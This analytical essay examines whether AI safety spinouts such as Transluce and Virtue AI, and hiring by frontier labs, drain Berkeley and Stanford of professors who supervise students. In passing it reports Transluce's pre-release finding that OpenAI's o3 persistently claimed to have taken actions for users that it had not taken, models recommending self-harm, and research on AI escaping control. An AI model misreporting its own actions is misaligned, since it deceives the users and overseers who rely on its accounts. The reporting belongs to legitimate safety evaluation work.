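Interviews suggest that companies compete with universities for researchers more than nonprofits do. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, spoke to engineering professors and department chairs at four universities, who disagreed about whether there was a brain drain but named companies as their rivals. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern University was trying to recruit a researcher when Google arranged for that person to meet its cofounder and its chief executive. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University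 of Chicago, lost a doctoral student to ByteDance. The article is about companies, so its omission of nonprofits is only weak evidence that nonprofits don't compete for the same people.

The small number of graduates involved also supports the spinouts' defenders. Of the 16 people who graduated from the Berkeley center over about eight years, five now work at nonprofits. Even if all five would have taken posts that otherwise stayed empty, they would account for five vacancies over that period, whereas departments left 85 posts unfilled in 2025 alone.

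### Quality and field

Spinouts can lower the quality of the professors universities hire even if every post is filled. If the three people who leave are a random draw from the 100 applicants, on average only 0.15 of them (3 × 5/100) would have been among the five hired, so usually nothing changes. But spinouts look for the same research ability as universities do. If the three best applicants leave, the universities hire the people ranked fourth to eighth. How much this matters depends on how quickly ability falls down the list. The 21 responses from departments that left a post empty because they found nobody who met their goals suggest that it sometimes falls quickly.

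A small difference in ability could still matter over a career of supervising students. But the effect is easy to overstate, because hiring committees make mistakes and some of the people they rank eighth will turn out better than those they rank second.

The effect on safety research is more worrying for the universities. If 10 of the 100 applicants work on safety and the departments ignore field when they hire, they can expect to hire 5 × 10/100 = 0.5 safety researchers. If the three who leave for the spinout are all safety researchers, 7 remain among 97 applicants, and the expected number falls by more than a quarter, to 5 × 7/97 = 0.36, even though the departments still hire five professors. Spinouts recruit safety researchers almost by definition, so they could shrink safety research on campus without making any department smaller.

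### Hiring at Berkeley and Stanford

CRA publishes only anonymous totals, so we can't tell how many posts either university advertised, how many it filled or whether it froze hiring in 2025 or 2026. The totals are split between public universities, such as Berkeley, and private ones, such as Stanford. Public universities filled 217 of 266 assistant professor searches in 2025 (82%), and private ones filled 86 of 122 (70%). Candidates probably turn down a famous university less often than either average suggests, though it also tends to pursue those with the most other offers. Academic Jobs reports that advertised posts fell by half in the American West and Northeast, again without naming its source.

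Nationally, the number of professors fell in 2025 after years of growth. The 89 departments that reported every year had 6.6% fewer assistant professors than the year before and 5.4% fewer full professors, while the associate rank shrank by only 1.1%. It was the first time since 2020 that all three ranks shrank together. Departments attributed few failed searches to their budgets. Only 7 of the 98 responses in CRA's survey described a vacancy that a department was leaving open for administrative reasons, the category most likely to include hiring freezes. That category might not include freezes that stopped departments from opening a search at all.

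Universities that lose funding don't always cut back on AI hiring. Johns Hopkins University lost $800 million in federal funding in 2025 and cut 2,000 workers, according to Sternlicht. At the same time, it was planning to hire more than 100 tenure-track professors for a $2 billion Data Science and AI Institute, and it received hundreds of applications.

If Berkeley or Stanford froze hiring, a graduate who joined a spinout would not shrink the faculty, because no posts would be open. But a professor who left could not be replaced until hiring resumed, so *r* would drop to zero and the whole departure would be a net loss.

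Berkeley has been hiring in computer science, and two new assistant professors, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, are affiliated with its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Pierson planned to take doctoral students from autumn 2025. Neither describes safety as her main subject. Pierson's research is about inequality and healthcare, according to CHAI, and Chang uses AI to study human behaviour and improve public health. Both also belong to Berkeley's program in Computational Precision Health, where Chang holds a joint appointment.

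Their appointments are still relevant to safety, since a student could learn a great deal about fairness or the social effects of AI from either of them. But a student who wants to study how an AI system might deceive its operators has no more supervisors than before. A count of professors would have been the same if Berkeley had hired two safety specialists instead.

Some researchers could fill such posts. CHAI lists seven research fellows, most of them postdocs, and departments hire more new assistant professors from among postdocs than from any other group. Ben Plaut, who has a Stanford doctorate, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs and believes that mishandling them causes many safety failures. Michael Cohen has worked out conditions under which an AI system that plans far ahead would be expected to escape human control, and designs for systems that would not. Either could apply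 for a post in AI. One center's fellows could not meet the whole country's demand, but Berkeley and Stanford need only a few safety professors each.

### Whether safety counts as a field

Universities can answer the worry about safety's share by pointing out that departments, not spinouts, decide which fields to hire in. A department that reserves a post for safety will fill it as easily from the 7 safety researchers who remain as from the original 10, and a department with no interest in safety will hire none of them in either case. On this view, the number of safety professors depends on what departments want, and departments are responsible for any shortage.

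The reply works best for narrowly defined posts. It works less well when a department advertises for anyone in AI and chooses the strongest applicant, because then the mix of applicants affects who is hired. It also depends on enough safety researchers remaining. If only three of the ten were good enough for the reserved post and all three had left, the department would have to leave it empty or give it to someone in another field.

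Departments appear to treat some specialties very differently. Security accounted for 21% of the posts advertised for 2026, if Academic Jobs is right, but for only 114 of the 1,807 doctorates with a known specialty in 2023–24 (6%). AI had 29% of the posts and 30% of the doctorates. This helps to explain why security graduates were more than twice as likely as AI graduates to go straight into a tenure-track post, though companies' demand for AI graduates must explain part of it too. The difference still suggests that a field's graduates do well when departments set out to hire in it, and safety researchers who study attacks on AI systems might do better by applying for posts in security.

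There is little sign that safety is a hiring field of its own. Siek and Batten sort new doctorates into 19 named specialties, some as narrow as operating systems and computing education, and safety is not among them. Safety researchers are presumably counted under AI, security or robotics. But the list reflects how CRA collects statistics, and a hiring committee advertising for an AI professor may well have safety in mind. People who do this work can get posts, as Jacob Steinhardt did at Berkeley and Sanmi Koyejo did at Stanford. Still, if a field has no posts of its own, its candidates have to compete with everyone else in AI, and a few more or fewer good candidates can make a difference.

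Fewer people will probably compete for faculty jobs in the future. New doctoral enrolments in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, and CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* projects that this will lead to fewer doctorates in the early 2030s and a smaller pool of people to hire. Departments plan to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but they may not be able to hire that many, because new bachelor's and master's enrolments have also fallen and many departments depend on the income from master's students. If departments do add these posts and the number of graduates falls, each candidate who leaves for a spinout will be harder to replace than one who leaves today.

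## Transluce and Virtue AI, founded by serving professors

When a professor founds an organization, a university can lose someone who already has students, courses and grants. Transluce, a nonprofit, and Virtue AI, a company, had six founders in total, four of whom had posts at Berkeley or Stanford.

| Founder | University post | Role in the spinout | Joined Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, professor | Transluce, chief executive | No |
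| Sarah Schwettmann | MIT, research scientist | Transluce, chief scientist | No |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley, professor | Virtue AI, board member | Yes |
| Carlos Guestrin | Stanford, professor | Virtue AI, chief scientist | Not among those named |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford, assistant professor | Virtue AI, chief responsible AI officer | Yes |
| Bo Li | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, faculty | Virtue AI, chief executive | Yes |

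### Why Transluce is off campus

Steinhardt and Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. In their launch letter, they argued that tools for understanding AI systems should be scalable and open. A modern system has too many internal signals, and can respond to too many different prompts, for people to check by hand, so they proposed training AI agents to check it and explain what they find. They wanted the tools to be open because companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in judging it safe. An independent nonprofit could publish its methods, take criticism from academics, companies and the public, and then help labs and governments adopt the results.

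These are good reasons not to do the work inside a frontier lab. They don't explain why Steinhardt didn't do it in his own research group, since Berkeley is independent of the labs and its professors publish their methods too.

A later fundraising page listed Transluce's target for the year as $11 million. About 60% ($6.6 million) was for expanding existing research by hiring research engineers, building a dedicated infrastructure team and spending ten times as much on compute. Another 15% was for testing newly released models and investigating urgent risks, 10% for governance, 10% for new lines of research and 5% for overhead.

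Some professors raise sums like this, but a university group consists mostly of doctoral students, who need to publish their own research and who leave after five or six years. Docent, Transluce's software for analysing how AI agents behave, has users at more than 25 organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. Someone has to maintain it, and a doctoral student can't easily turn that work into a dissertation.

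Campus groups can still produce things that the whole field uses. Steinhardt helped design MMLU, the most common test of what AI systems know and can do, while a professor at Berkeley. But unlike a test, which needs little staff after its release, software with outside users needs engineers for as long as people use it. Transluce's case for working off campus is therefore strong for its software and weaker for its research.

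Much of that research is close to what a university safety group does. Transluce trains AI models, called investigator agents, to search for prompts that make another model behave in a particular way. One of its training methods, PRBO, is designed to find behaviour that is rare but realistic enough for an ordinary user to encounter. Transluce used it to find that some models with publicly available parameters would recommend self-harm. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken.

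Another tool, Monitor, shows which neurons (small units inside a model) are active as the model answers. A reader of the launch letter asked one of Meta's Llama models how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor grouped together some active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

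Berkeley students might have written some of these papers if Steinhardt had kept all his projects on campus. They can still use the results, because Transluce releases much of its work openly. Academic groups at Princeton and Illinois use Docent, for example. But students learn less from using a tool than from inventing one, so releasing the work openly makes up for only part of any loss.

### Transluce's staff and money

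Transluce does not appear to recruit mainly from Berkeley and Stanford. Its fundraising page and MATS's page on its mentors name four people, and Steinhardt is the only one with a stated tie to either university. Schwettmann took her doctorate at MIT. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance, came from the federal government, and Neil Chowdhury, a member of the founding team, had worked on safety at OpenAI. The other technical staff include former start-up founders and former Google DeepMind research scientists. Four people are too few to represent the whole staff, and some of the engineers may well have studied at Berkeley or Stanford.

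Transluce says it regularly competes with the top AI labs for talent and wins. It has reason to claim this because it is asking for donations, but Chowdhury's move from OpenAI is consistent with the claim. A recruit who chose Transluce over a lab was probably not about to become a professor, so *p* is low. Transluce competes for these people more with OpenAI and Google DeepMind than with Berkeley.

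Transluce may compete with Berkeley for money. Earned revenue provides about 20% of its funding, so if the $11 million came in the same proportions, donors would give $8.8 million. If a tenth of those donations would otherwise have gone to safety groups at Berkeley and Stanford, the groups would lose $880,000 a year, enough for almost nine doctoral students at $100,000 each in stipend, tuition and other expenses. A count of departures would miss this loss because nobody would have left the university. Nobody has published an estimate of the share of donations diverted from the two campuses. It could be close to zero, since a donor who wants to pay for an infrastructure team has little reason to give to a university instead.

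### Steinhardt's time at Berkeley

Steinhardt is still on the Berkeley faculty, so the university has not lost him to Transluce. His MATS biography lists him as an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, while his Singapore Conference on AI biography, from April 2025, lists him as an associate professor. The difference in rank matters because an associate professor at Berkeley normally has tenure and can more safely spend time elsewhere. Whether Transluce has reduced the training his students receive depends on how much time he has left for them.

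Both universities limit outside work to about a day a week. The University of California, whose rules cover Berkeley, allows a professor on the usual nine-month appointment 39 days of paid outside professional work during the academic year. UC professors need advance approval to found or run an outside organization. Stanford allows 13 days a quarter, or 39 days over the three quarters of the teaching year. It is stricter about management and bars professors on full-time duty from having significant managerial responsibilities elsewhere.

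Berkeley's limit does not cover summers when the university doesn't pay the professor. A founder who worked at a nonprofit five days a week through a 13-week summer would add 65 days to the 39 the limit allows, for a total of 104, or 40% of a 260-day working year. A professor who works more than that as chief executive needs a leave of absence or a part-time appointment.

Running a nonprofit that wants to raise $11 million a year seems to require more than 40% of a full-time job. Berkeley may have reduced Steinhardt's appointment, or he may delegate a great deal to Schwettmann and work long hours. His biographies list his titles but not his courses, leave or number of doctoral students, so they don't show whether students have received less training.

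The permitted day a week is not trivial either, since a group the size of Koyejo's would need about that much time each week for student meetings at Gleave's minimum of an hour per student every other week. A founder who uses the full allowance can keep every meeting by spending less time on other work, such as reading drafts or writing grant applications, but students would probably notice eventually.

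Steinhardt also mentors people outside the university. He, Schwettmann and Chowdhury supervise fellows at MATS and offer more than two hours of individual meetings a week, at least four times Gleave's minimum. Over a twelve-week programme, a fellow would get at least 24 hours, almost as much as a doctoral student on the minimum gets in a year. But the doctoral student's meetings continue for about five years, long enough to learn from several failed projects. Transluce also looks for experienced software engineers or researchers who can "hit the ground running", so its fellows are not all beginners. This mentoring replaces part of what Berkeley students may have lost, but it goes to different people and lasts a much shorter time.

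Whether Transluce caused any loss in student training depends on what Steinhardt would have done without it. He worked at OpenAI before he became a professor, so he could probably have gone back to a frontier lab. If he would have done so, Transluce kept him on campus part-time. But he left OpenAI for a university, which suggests that he values academic work and might have stayed at Berkeley full-time. At a lab he would have had more compute, but he could not have offered the public an independent check on the labs' products, which is the main purpose he and Schwettmann gave for Transluce.

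### Virtue AI before the Meta deal

Virtue AI sells security for AI systems to other companies. It offers automated red teaming, in which software attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and runtime guardrails, which check a system in use and try to block harmful behaviour. It also sells tools that help companies track their AI systems and comply with rules. It has worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In April 2025 it announced a $30 million funding round co-led by Lightspeed.

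Transluce, a nonprofit, does similar work to Virtue AI, a company. It also tests models for weaknesses and works with labs and governments. For the universities, the bigger difference is in the founders' jobs. Virtue AI's chief executive was Li, who taught at Illinois, and Song of Berkeley only joined the board. Transluce's chief executive teaches at Berkeley. A board seat normally takes a few days a year, well within the 39-day limit, so founding Virtue AI probably took less faculty time from Berkeley than founding Transluce did.

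The titles of the two Stanford founders, Guestrin and Koyejo, both sound managerial, and Stanford bars professors on full-time duty from jobs with significant managerial responsibilities. But a start-up can give an impressive title to someone who advises it for a few hours a week. Without knowing how many people each man managed or how many days he worked, nobody can tell from the titles whether their students lost anything.

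Koyejo's large Stanford group is some evidence that he could combine the two jobs, since a professor withdrawing from supervision would probably have a smaller one. But he may have taken on most of his doctoral students before he helped found the company.

### The move to Meta

In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and other Virtue AI staff for Meta Superintelligence Labs, its advanced AI division. According to an internal post seen by Axios, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* cites a report by The Information that dates Koyejo's and Li's moves to July. Meta may have announced the hires in June, before the two started work.

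Meta hired Virtue AI's chief executive, two other founders and part of its team, but did not buy the company. Guestrin was not among the founders Axios named. Axios compared the deal to Meta's hiring in March of the founders and team of Dreamer, another start-up. Meta did not disclose the terms for Virtue AI, and it was unclear whether the company would continue independently, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session*. Even if it does, it has lost most of what its investors paid for.

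Koyejo's case is the clearest test of how such a move affects students. Before the move, he taught courses directly relevant to safety. Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo* lists him as teaching CS329H, on how machines learn from human preferences, in an autumn quarter, and CS221, a broad introduction to AI, in the spring. He also worked with the Stanford Center for AI Safety on attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses. According to 张, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source language model.

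The Information could not establish whether he would keep teaching or take full leave. Stanford's web pages suggest that he did not resign. On 21 July, Stanford University's *Sanmi Koyejo* still listed him as an assistant professor and the leader of his research group. On 1 September, Stanford RegLab's *Sanmi Koyejo* listed him as an assistant professor and a co-founder of Virtue AI. These pages are modest evidence, because universities often update them late. But a full-time job at Meta would not fit into 13 days a quarter, so he must have needed leave or a part-time arrangement at one of the two employers once the summer was over.

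Song's position was similar. She confirmed the move on LinkedIn and was to be vice president of AI research, according to TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta*, which still described her as a Berkeley professor. She also co-directs a Berkeley research center on responsible and decentralized AI. A vice president who reports to the head of a division can hardly do the job in one day a week. She too probably kept her professorship by taking leave, but no public document shows whether she did.

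If any university lost Li, it was Illinois. The drain argument is about Berkeley and Stanford, so a count of Virtue AI's founders who joined Meta would overstate those two universities' loss by half. Koyejo is also an adjunct associate professor at Illinois, a title that is usually part-time or unpaid. Spinouts bring together people from several universities, so the harm they do can fall on universities the argument doesn't mention.

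### Leave, and the return from Meta

Both universities grant unpaid leave, normally for up to a year at a time, and generally don't extend it much beyond two years. The professor keeps the post, so the department can't hire a permanent replacement and has to find someone else to teach the courses or cancel them. Doctoral students usually keep their adviser, who may meet them less often or share the advising with a colleague. For a year or two, leave can therefore be worse for students than a resignation, although a resignation harms the university much more in the long run.

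Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who use academic leave to join AI labs to stay in industry, according to 张. He thinks researchers who have had a company's computing resources will find it hard to go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment. If he is right, universities should count many leaves as departures that are not yet official. He knows the people involved, but this is still a forecast, and he has an interest in persuading others that universities need more compute.

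Meta was letting the Virtue AI team go by 2 October, about four months after it joined. Gold reported that a Meta spokesman blamed a clash of working styles. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* named Li, Song and Koyejo among those leaving. A day later, 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*, still described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of her center. This is consistent with her never having given up the post, though the reporter may have copied an older biography.

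The timing limits the damage to teaching. Most of the four months fell in the summer, when professors rarely teach regular courses. Stanford's autumn quarter starts in late September, so Koyejo could have missed only its first days. Berkeley's autumn semester starts in late August, so Song could have missed more than a month of it. But departments settle their timetables well in advance. If either professor had arranged a full year's leave, their department would have reassigned or dropped their courses, and leaving Meta in October would not have returned them to teaching before the spring.

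Doctoral admissions give professors more time to return. Both universities take applications around December for the following autumn, so a professor back by October could still choose new students for 2027. One who stayed on leave might skip a year. A group that normally takes three students would then have three fewer for the next five or six years, even after the professor returned, and that loss would last longer than any disruption to a single course.

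If Song and Koyejo were on leave and come back, the case shows at most a temporary departure, with no net loss by the end of the academic year. If either moves to another frontier lab, the net loss is one professor until the department fills the post, and Meta's decision to end the arrangement would have changed only which company employs that professor. The loss to student training probably lies between a few weeks of reduced supervision and a lost year of courses and admissions.

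### Whether the company caused the move

Supporters of the drain argument can cite Virtue AI as evidence in a way they can't cite Transluce. Two Berkeley and Stanford professors founded a company and so became part of a team that Meta could hire in a single deal, with colleagues they already knew and a product related to the job. A professor who might have refused an individual offer could find this one harder to turn down. On this view, a commercial spinout leads professors from campus to a frontier lab even if the founders never planned to leave.

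But Meta had strong reasons to want these people anyway. Wallstreetcn described Song as the most cited scholar in computer security in one ranking and a pioneer in the security of AI agents, which Meta was trying to improve. Frontier labs were also hiring other well-known professors in 2026 who had no part in safety spinouts. Nor did founding Virtue AI make a move to Meta inevitable, since Guestrin, who held a senior title at the startup, was not among the founders named in the deal.

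The loss of faculty time attributable to Virtue AI depends heavily on whether Song and Koyejo would have left anyway. As a rough illustration, suppose each had a one in four chance of joining a frontier lab that summer without Virtue AI. The company would then account for 0.75 of each departure, or 1.5 for the two. If both were away for four months, the loss would be 1.5 × 4/12 = 0.5 of a year of one professor's work. If both were away for a full year, it would be 1.5 years. If their chance of going anyway was nine in ten, the losses would be about 0.07 and 0.2 of a year. All of these are small next to a professor's whole career, but they would be much larger if one of the two never returned.

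A short spell in industry may even help students. Gonzalez described a healthy cycle in which researchers go to companies, learn things they could not learn on campus, and bring that knowledge back to the classroom. Koyejo's courses cover how models learn from people, and four months inside a company that trains large models might improve those courses. That is a short time to learn much, though, and former employees usually can't teach what their employer considers confidential.

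## Professors hired by frontier labs

Meta hired Song and Koyejo in a year when frontier labs were recruiting professors from many fields, most of whom had no connection to a safety spinout. If the labs take many more safety researchers than the spinouts do, discouraging spinouts would keep few supervisors at the universities. The comparison depends on which professors are counted, since a physicist who joins OpenAI would not have supervised a thesis on AI safety.

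### Two Berkeley professors

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist, studies how robots and other AI systems can work with people. As one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers, she helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, and she later supervised Biyik's postdoctoral work. In early 2024 she became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The job offers a safety researcher a large staff and a chance to work on models before the company releases them. Both probably mattered to her, though pay and other reasons may have too. No spinout could have matched the offer. The Alignment Research Center, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety existed by then, but the last was still small, and Transluce had not yet launched. Google DeepMind already employed people she knew from Berkeley, including Shah, and three of the 16 graduates in the Berkeley count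 now work there.

The drain argument fits Dragan better than it fits anyone who has joined a spinout. She already had a faculty post and a record of training safety researchers, so her *p*, the chance that she would otherwise have been a professor, was close to 1. But moving to a lab doesn't necessarily stop a professor from supervising students. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time and continue training students, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Anasse Bari of New York University told the magazine that competition for talent had made such arrangements rarer, while other professors saw no change.

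Jelani Nelson, who chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, took leave in July 2026 to join Anthropic. He is a theorist who designs algorithms for processing very large amounts of data with little memory, and he was not a safety researcher before he left. Wu (2026), in *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*, placed him in Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. The team is uncertain because Wu's essay is a personal report.

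His leave is therefore a loss to Berkeley but not a safety departure. For now, students of algorithms have one fewer possible adviser, and a safety student might have taken one of his courses. A safety spinout is unlikely to have hired him for his work on algorithms, so he would probably be at Anthropic or another lab even if none of the five had existed.

### The 2026 counts

The most widely repeated count comes from an article in The Atlantic. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, the article found that more than 80 current and former professors work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and observers think the true number is higher. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports the same figure in almost the same words, so it adds no independent support. Another number attributed to The Atlantic, at least 22 moves in 2026, deserves less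 weight because De Agostini's account does not include it. If both numbers are right, about a quarter of the professors moved this year.

The 80 are losses of different kinds. They include former professors, some of whom may have left academia years ago, and current ones, some of whom may work for a company one day a week. They come from many fields. Anthropic's recruits include a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, an analytic philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin, an economist from Stanford and Berkeley's department chair. OpenAI has hired mathematicians and physicists, including specialists in black holes and string theory. Meta hired at least three computer science professors within a few weeks, probably Li, Song and Koyejo.

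Even so, the labs' 80 professors far outnumber those who founded spinouts. The five spinouts have five professors among their founders, Steinhardt, Song, Guestrin, Koyejo and Li, all of whom kept a university post when they founded their organizations. The 16-to-one ratio probably overstates the difference, because the 80 come from every university and the five only from organizations with a Berkeley or Stanford founder. Counting professors who work for safety nonprofits they didn't found would also raise the spinouts' total.

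Stanford's losses in 2026 extend beyond computer science. Between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired economists who study AI's effect on jobs from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) names two of them, Anton Korinek of Virginia, who went to Anthropic, and Alex Imas of Chicago, who went to Google DeepMind. In September Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty to the labs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this year.

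An independent economist can be as useful to the public debate about AI as a safety researcher, and some observers worry that corporate backing will affect what these economists study. But Stanford's business school trains few doctoral students in AI safety, so its losses are weak evidence about the shortage of supervisors.

Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez said that departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects were more serious than most people realised, 张 reports. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, is mainly concerned about open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. She argues that a steady flow of leading researchers to labs that build closed models will make it harder for the West to compete with China's open ones.

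Gonzalez's worry applies to any employer that takes a professor off campus. Chayes's worry applies much more to frontier labs than to a nonprofit such as Transluce, which releases many of its tools openly. Her worry would apply to Virtue AI, which sells its software, though that company does not train the kind of large model she has in mind. Both Chayes and Gonzalez have a stake in the matter.

### How the 42,000-researcher study worked

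Counts of well-known professors leave out most of the people who move. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) used publications and payroll records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021.

Neither kind of record would have been enough alone. Microsoft Academic Graph, an open database of research papers, lists authors and their institutions but not their pay, and it has no new entries for researchers who stop publishing. Census Bureau records, which draw on employers' unemployment insurance reports, show a person's employer and quarterly earnings but not their publications.

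To link papers to Census records, the economists first searched the records for people with a name matching each author's who lived within 50 miles of the author's institution. They then found the institution in the Census register of employers and checked which of these people had been on its payroll within two years of the paper's publication. If several people called J. Lee lived near Stanford, for example, the payroll could show which one worked there.

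This method matched 63% of paper-author pairs. It missed some people who lived far from the institution named on their papers, and 16% of authors had only an initial for a first or last name in the database. The match rate was stable throughout the period, so gaps in the matching probably did not create the trends.

A researcher counted as working on AI if they had published most in one of seven subjects, including machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. The economists classified people as academic if their best-paid job was at a university, college or business school, and as in industry otherwise.

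By that definition, the share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The proportion of academic researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. If nobody joined or returned, a group of 100 would lose 29 people over ten years at the later rate, compared with 20 at the earlier rate. The oldest of the five spinouts was founded in 2021, so spinouts cannot have caused the shift to industry, which was largely complete by 2019.

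### Pay

The pay gap is widest among the best-paid researchers. The figures below show pay at about the top 1% mark in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| Top 1% mark | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

The pay gap grew fivefold in 20 years. The true gap is probably larger, because the records include pay from exercised stock options but not the value of options people still hold. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%, so something specific to AI was driving up pay.

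More recent lab offers are higher still. Exame, using May 2026 figures from the pay website Levels.fyi, gives $300,000 a year or more for fairly junior posts and up to $925,000 for senior researchers. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up. It also describes the growing practice of hiring a start-up's star staff without buying the company, which is what Meta did with Virtue AI.

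Most professors will never receive an offer like that, so average gains are a better guide. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved from academia to industry earned 63% more than those who moved between academic jobs. For scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%. Both groups had changed jobs, so the difference is not simply the raise that people tend to get when they look for a new job.

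The labs also appeal most to early-career researchers. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 paper that used a model based on nearly seven million papers to study who moves to industry. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and an average number of citations. The ratio compares two very different groups and does not measure how many people moved. But someone at that stage may be a postdoc about to become a professor, or an assistant professor who has just begun to supervise, and if either left, a university would lose most of a career of teaching.

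None of these sources compares the labs' pay with a safety nonprofit's. A nonprofit cannot offer shares, and The News International lists the labs' possible stock market listings among their attractions for professors. A researcher who chooses a nonprofit or a university over a lab therefore probably cares about something other than money. This gives some support to the drain argument, because spinouts and universities may be competing for the same small group of people who would not simply take the highest salary.

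### Publishing after a move

When professors leave for industry, other researchers lose some of the papers those professors would have written. To measure this, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from academia to industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of the same age and field who moved between academic jobs in the same year. They tracked both groups for three years before and after the move. The two groups' publishing had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the later difference came from the move itself.

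Three years after moving to industry, researchers wrote about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third, and they obtained more than six times as many patents.

The loss may be smaller for safety research. De Agostini reports that the research labs still publish tends to focus on safety rather than on what their most advanced models can do. Emmons may be an example, since some of his work on deception became public even though he is at Google DeepMind. But safety research at a lab can involve confidential details of its models, and the labs choose what to release.

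The figure for papers measures a loss to the field and cannot show how much training students lose. A professor who publishes less may do students little harm if they still meet, while one who leaves campus no longer advises them, even if the publishing continues.

### How many come back

About 70% of the researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later, according to Akcigit and colleagues. That fits Gonzalez's expectation that most colleagues on leave at labs will not return, but the study covered a different group. Many of its researchers were young, and some were doctoral students who had published before taking a job at a company. Unlike them, a professor on leave has a faculty post to return to, which should make a return more likely. Pay at the labs has risen since the study ended, which should make a return less likely.

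Some professors who took leave to work at AI companies have returned to their universities, and others have stayed in industry. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud and returned in 2018, although she later co-founded a company, World Labs. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at Illinois who works on decision theory and AI, gave up his tenured post to stay at Anthropic after a leave there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on academic leave in March 2026, and it is too early to know whether he will return.

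If Nelson is as likely to stay in industry as the average researcher in the study, Berkeley should expect to lose 0.7 of a professor from his move. If tenured professors are half as likely to stay in industry, the expected loss is 0.35.

### What the study cannot show

Akcigit and colleagues did not track safety research separately, and it falls within several of their seven subjects. Their data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most of the spinouts existed. They classified every job outside higher education in the payroll records as "industry", so someone who left Berkeley for the Alignment Research Center would count the same as someone who left for Google.

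They also don't report figures for Berkeley or Stanford. Census rules forbid publishing statistics about very small groups, such as the AI safety researchers in one department. The two universities might lose more people than average because they are near the labs and have well-known researchers. Or they might keep more, because candidates who could work anywhere often prefer a famous university.

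The economists found that moves increasingly went to established companies, meaning those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. By their founding dates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would all have been too young in 2021, and Google only reached 20 in 2018. The increase therefore reflects hiring by large, older technology companies more than by frontier labs, although the pay data suggest that both were competing for the same people.

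### Berkeley and Stanford professors at the labs

At least five Berkeley and Stanford professors have taken jobs at frontier labs since the beginning of 2024.

| Professor | University | Lab | Work at the lab | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Leads safety and alignment | Yes |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic | Reportedly pretraining | No |
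| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Meta, June to October 2026 | Vice president of AI research | Yes, mainly security |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta, about June to October 2026 | Fundamental AI research | Yes |
| An economist | Stanford | Anthropic | Economics | No |

No Berkeley or Stanford professor appears to have resigned to join one of the five spinouts, while five, including three safety researchers, moved to full-time jobs at frontier labs.

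A count of people doesn't show how long they were away or how much time the founders spent on their spinouts. A rough comparison of working years, covering only safety researchers, gives a closer result. Dragan has been at Google DeepMind for about 2.5 years, and Song and Koyejo each spent about four months at Meta, for a total of about 3.2 years. If Steinhardt has spent 40% of his time on Transluce for two years, the most that Berkeley's outside-work rules would normally allow, the spinouts have taken 0.8 years.

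| Assumptions, each added to those above | Labs | Spinouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan away full-time, Steinhardt at 40% | 3.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Virtue AI responsible for three-quarters of the time at Meta | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Guestrin, Song and Koyejo each gave Virtue AI 39 days a year for two years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |
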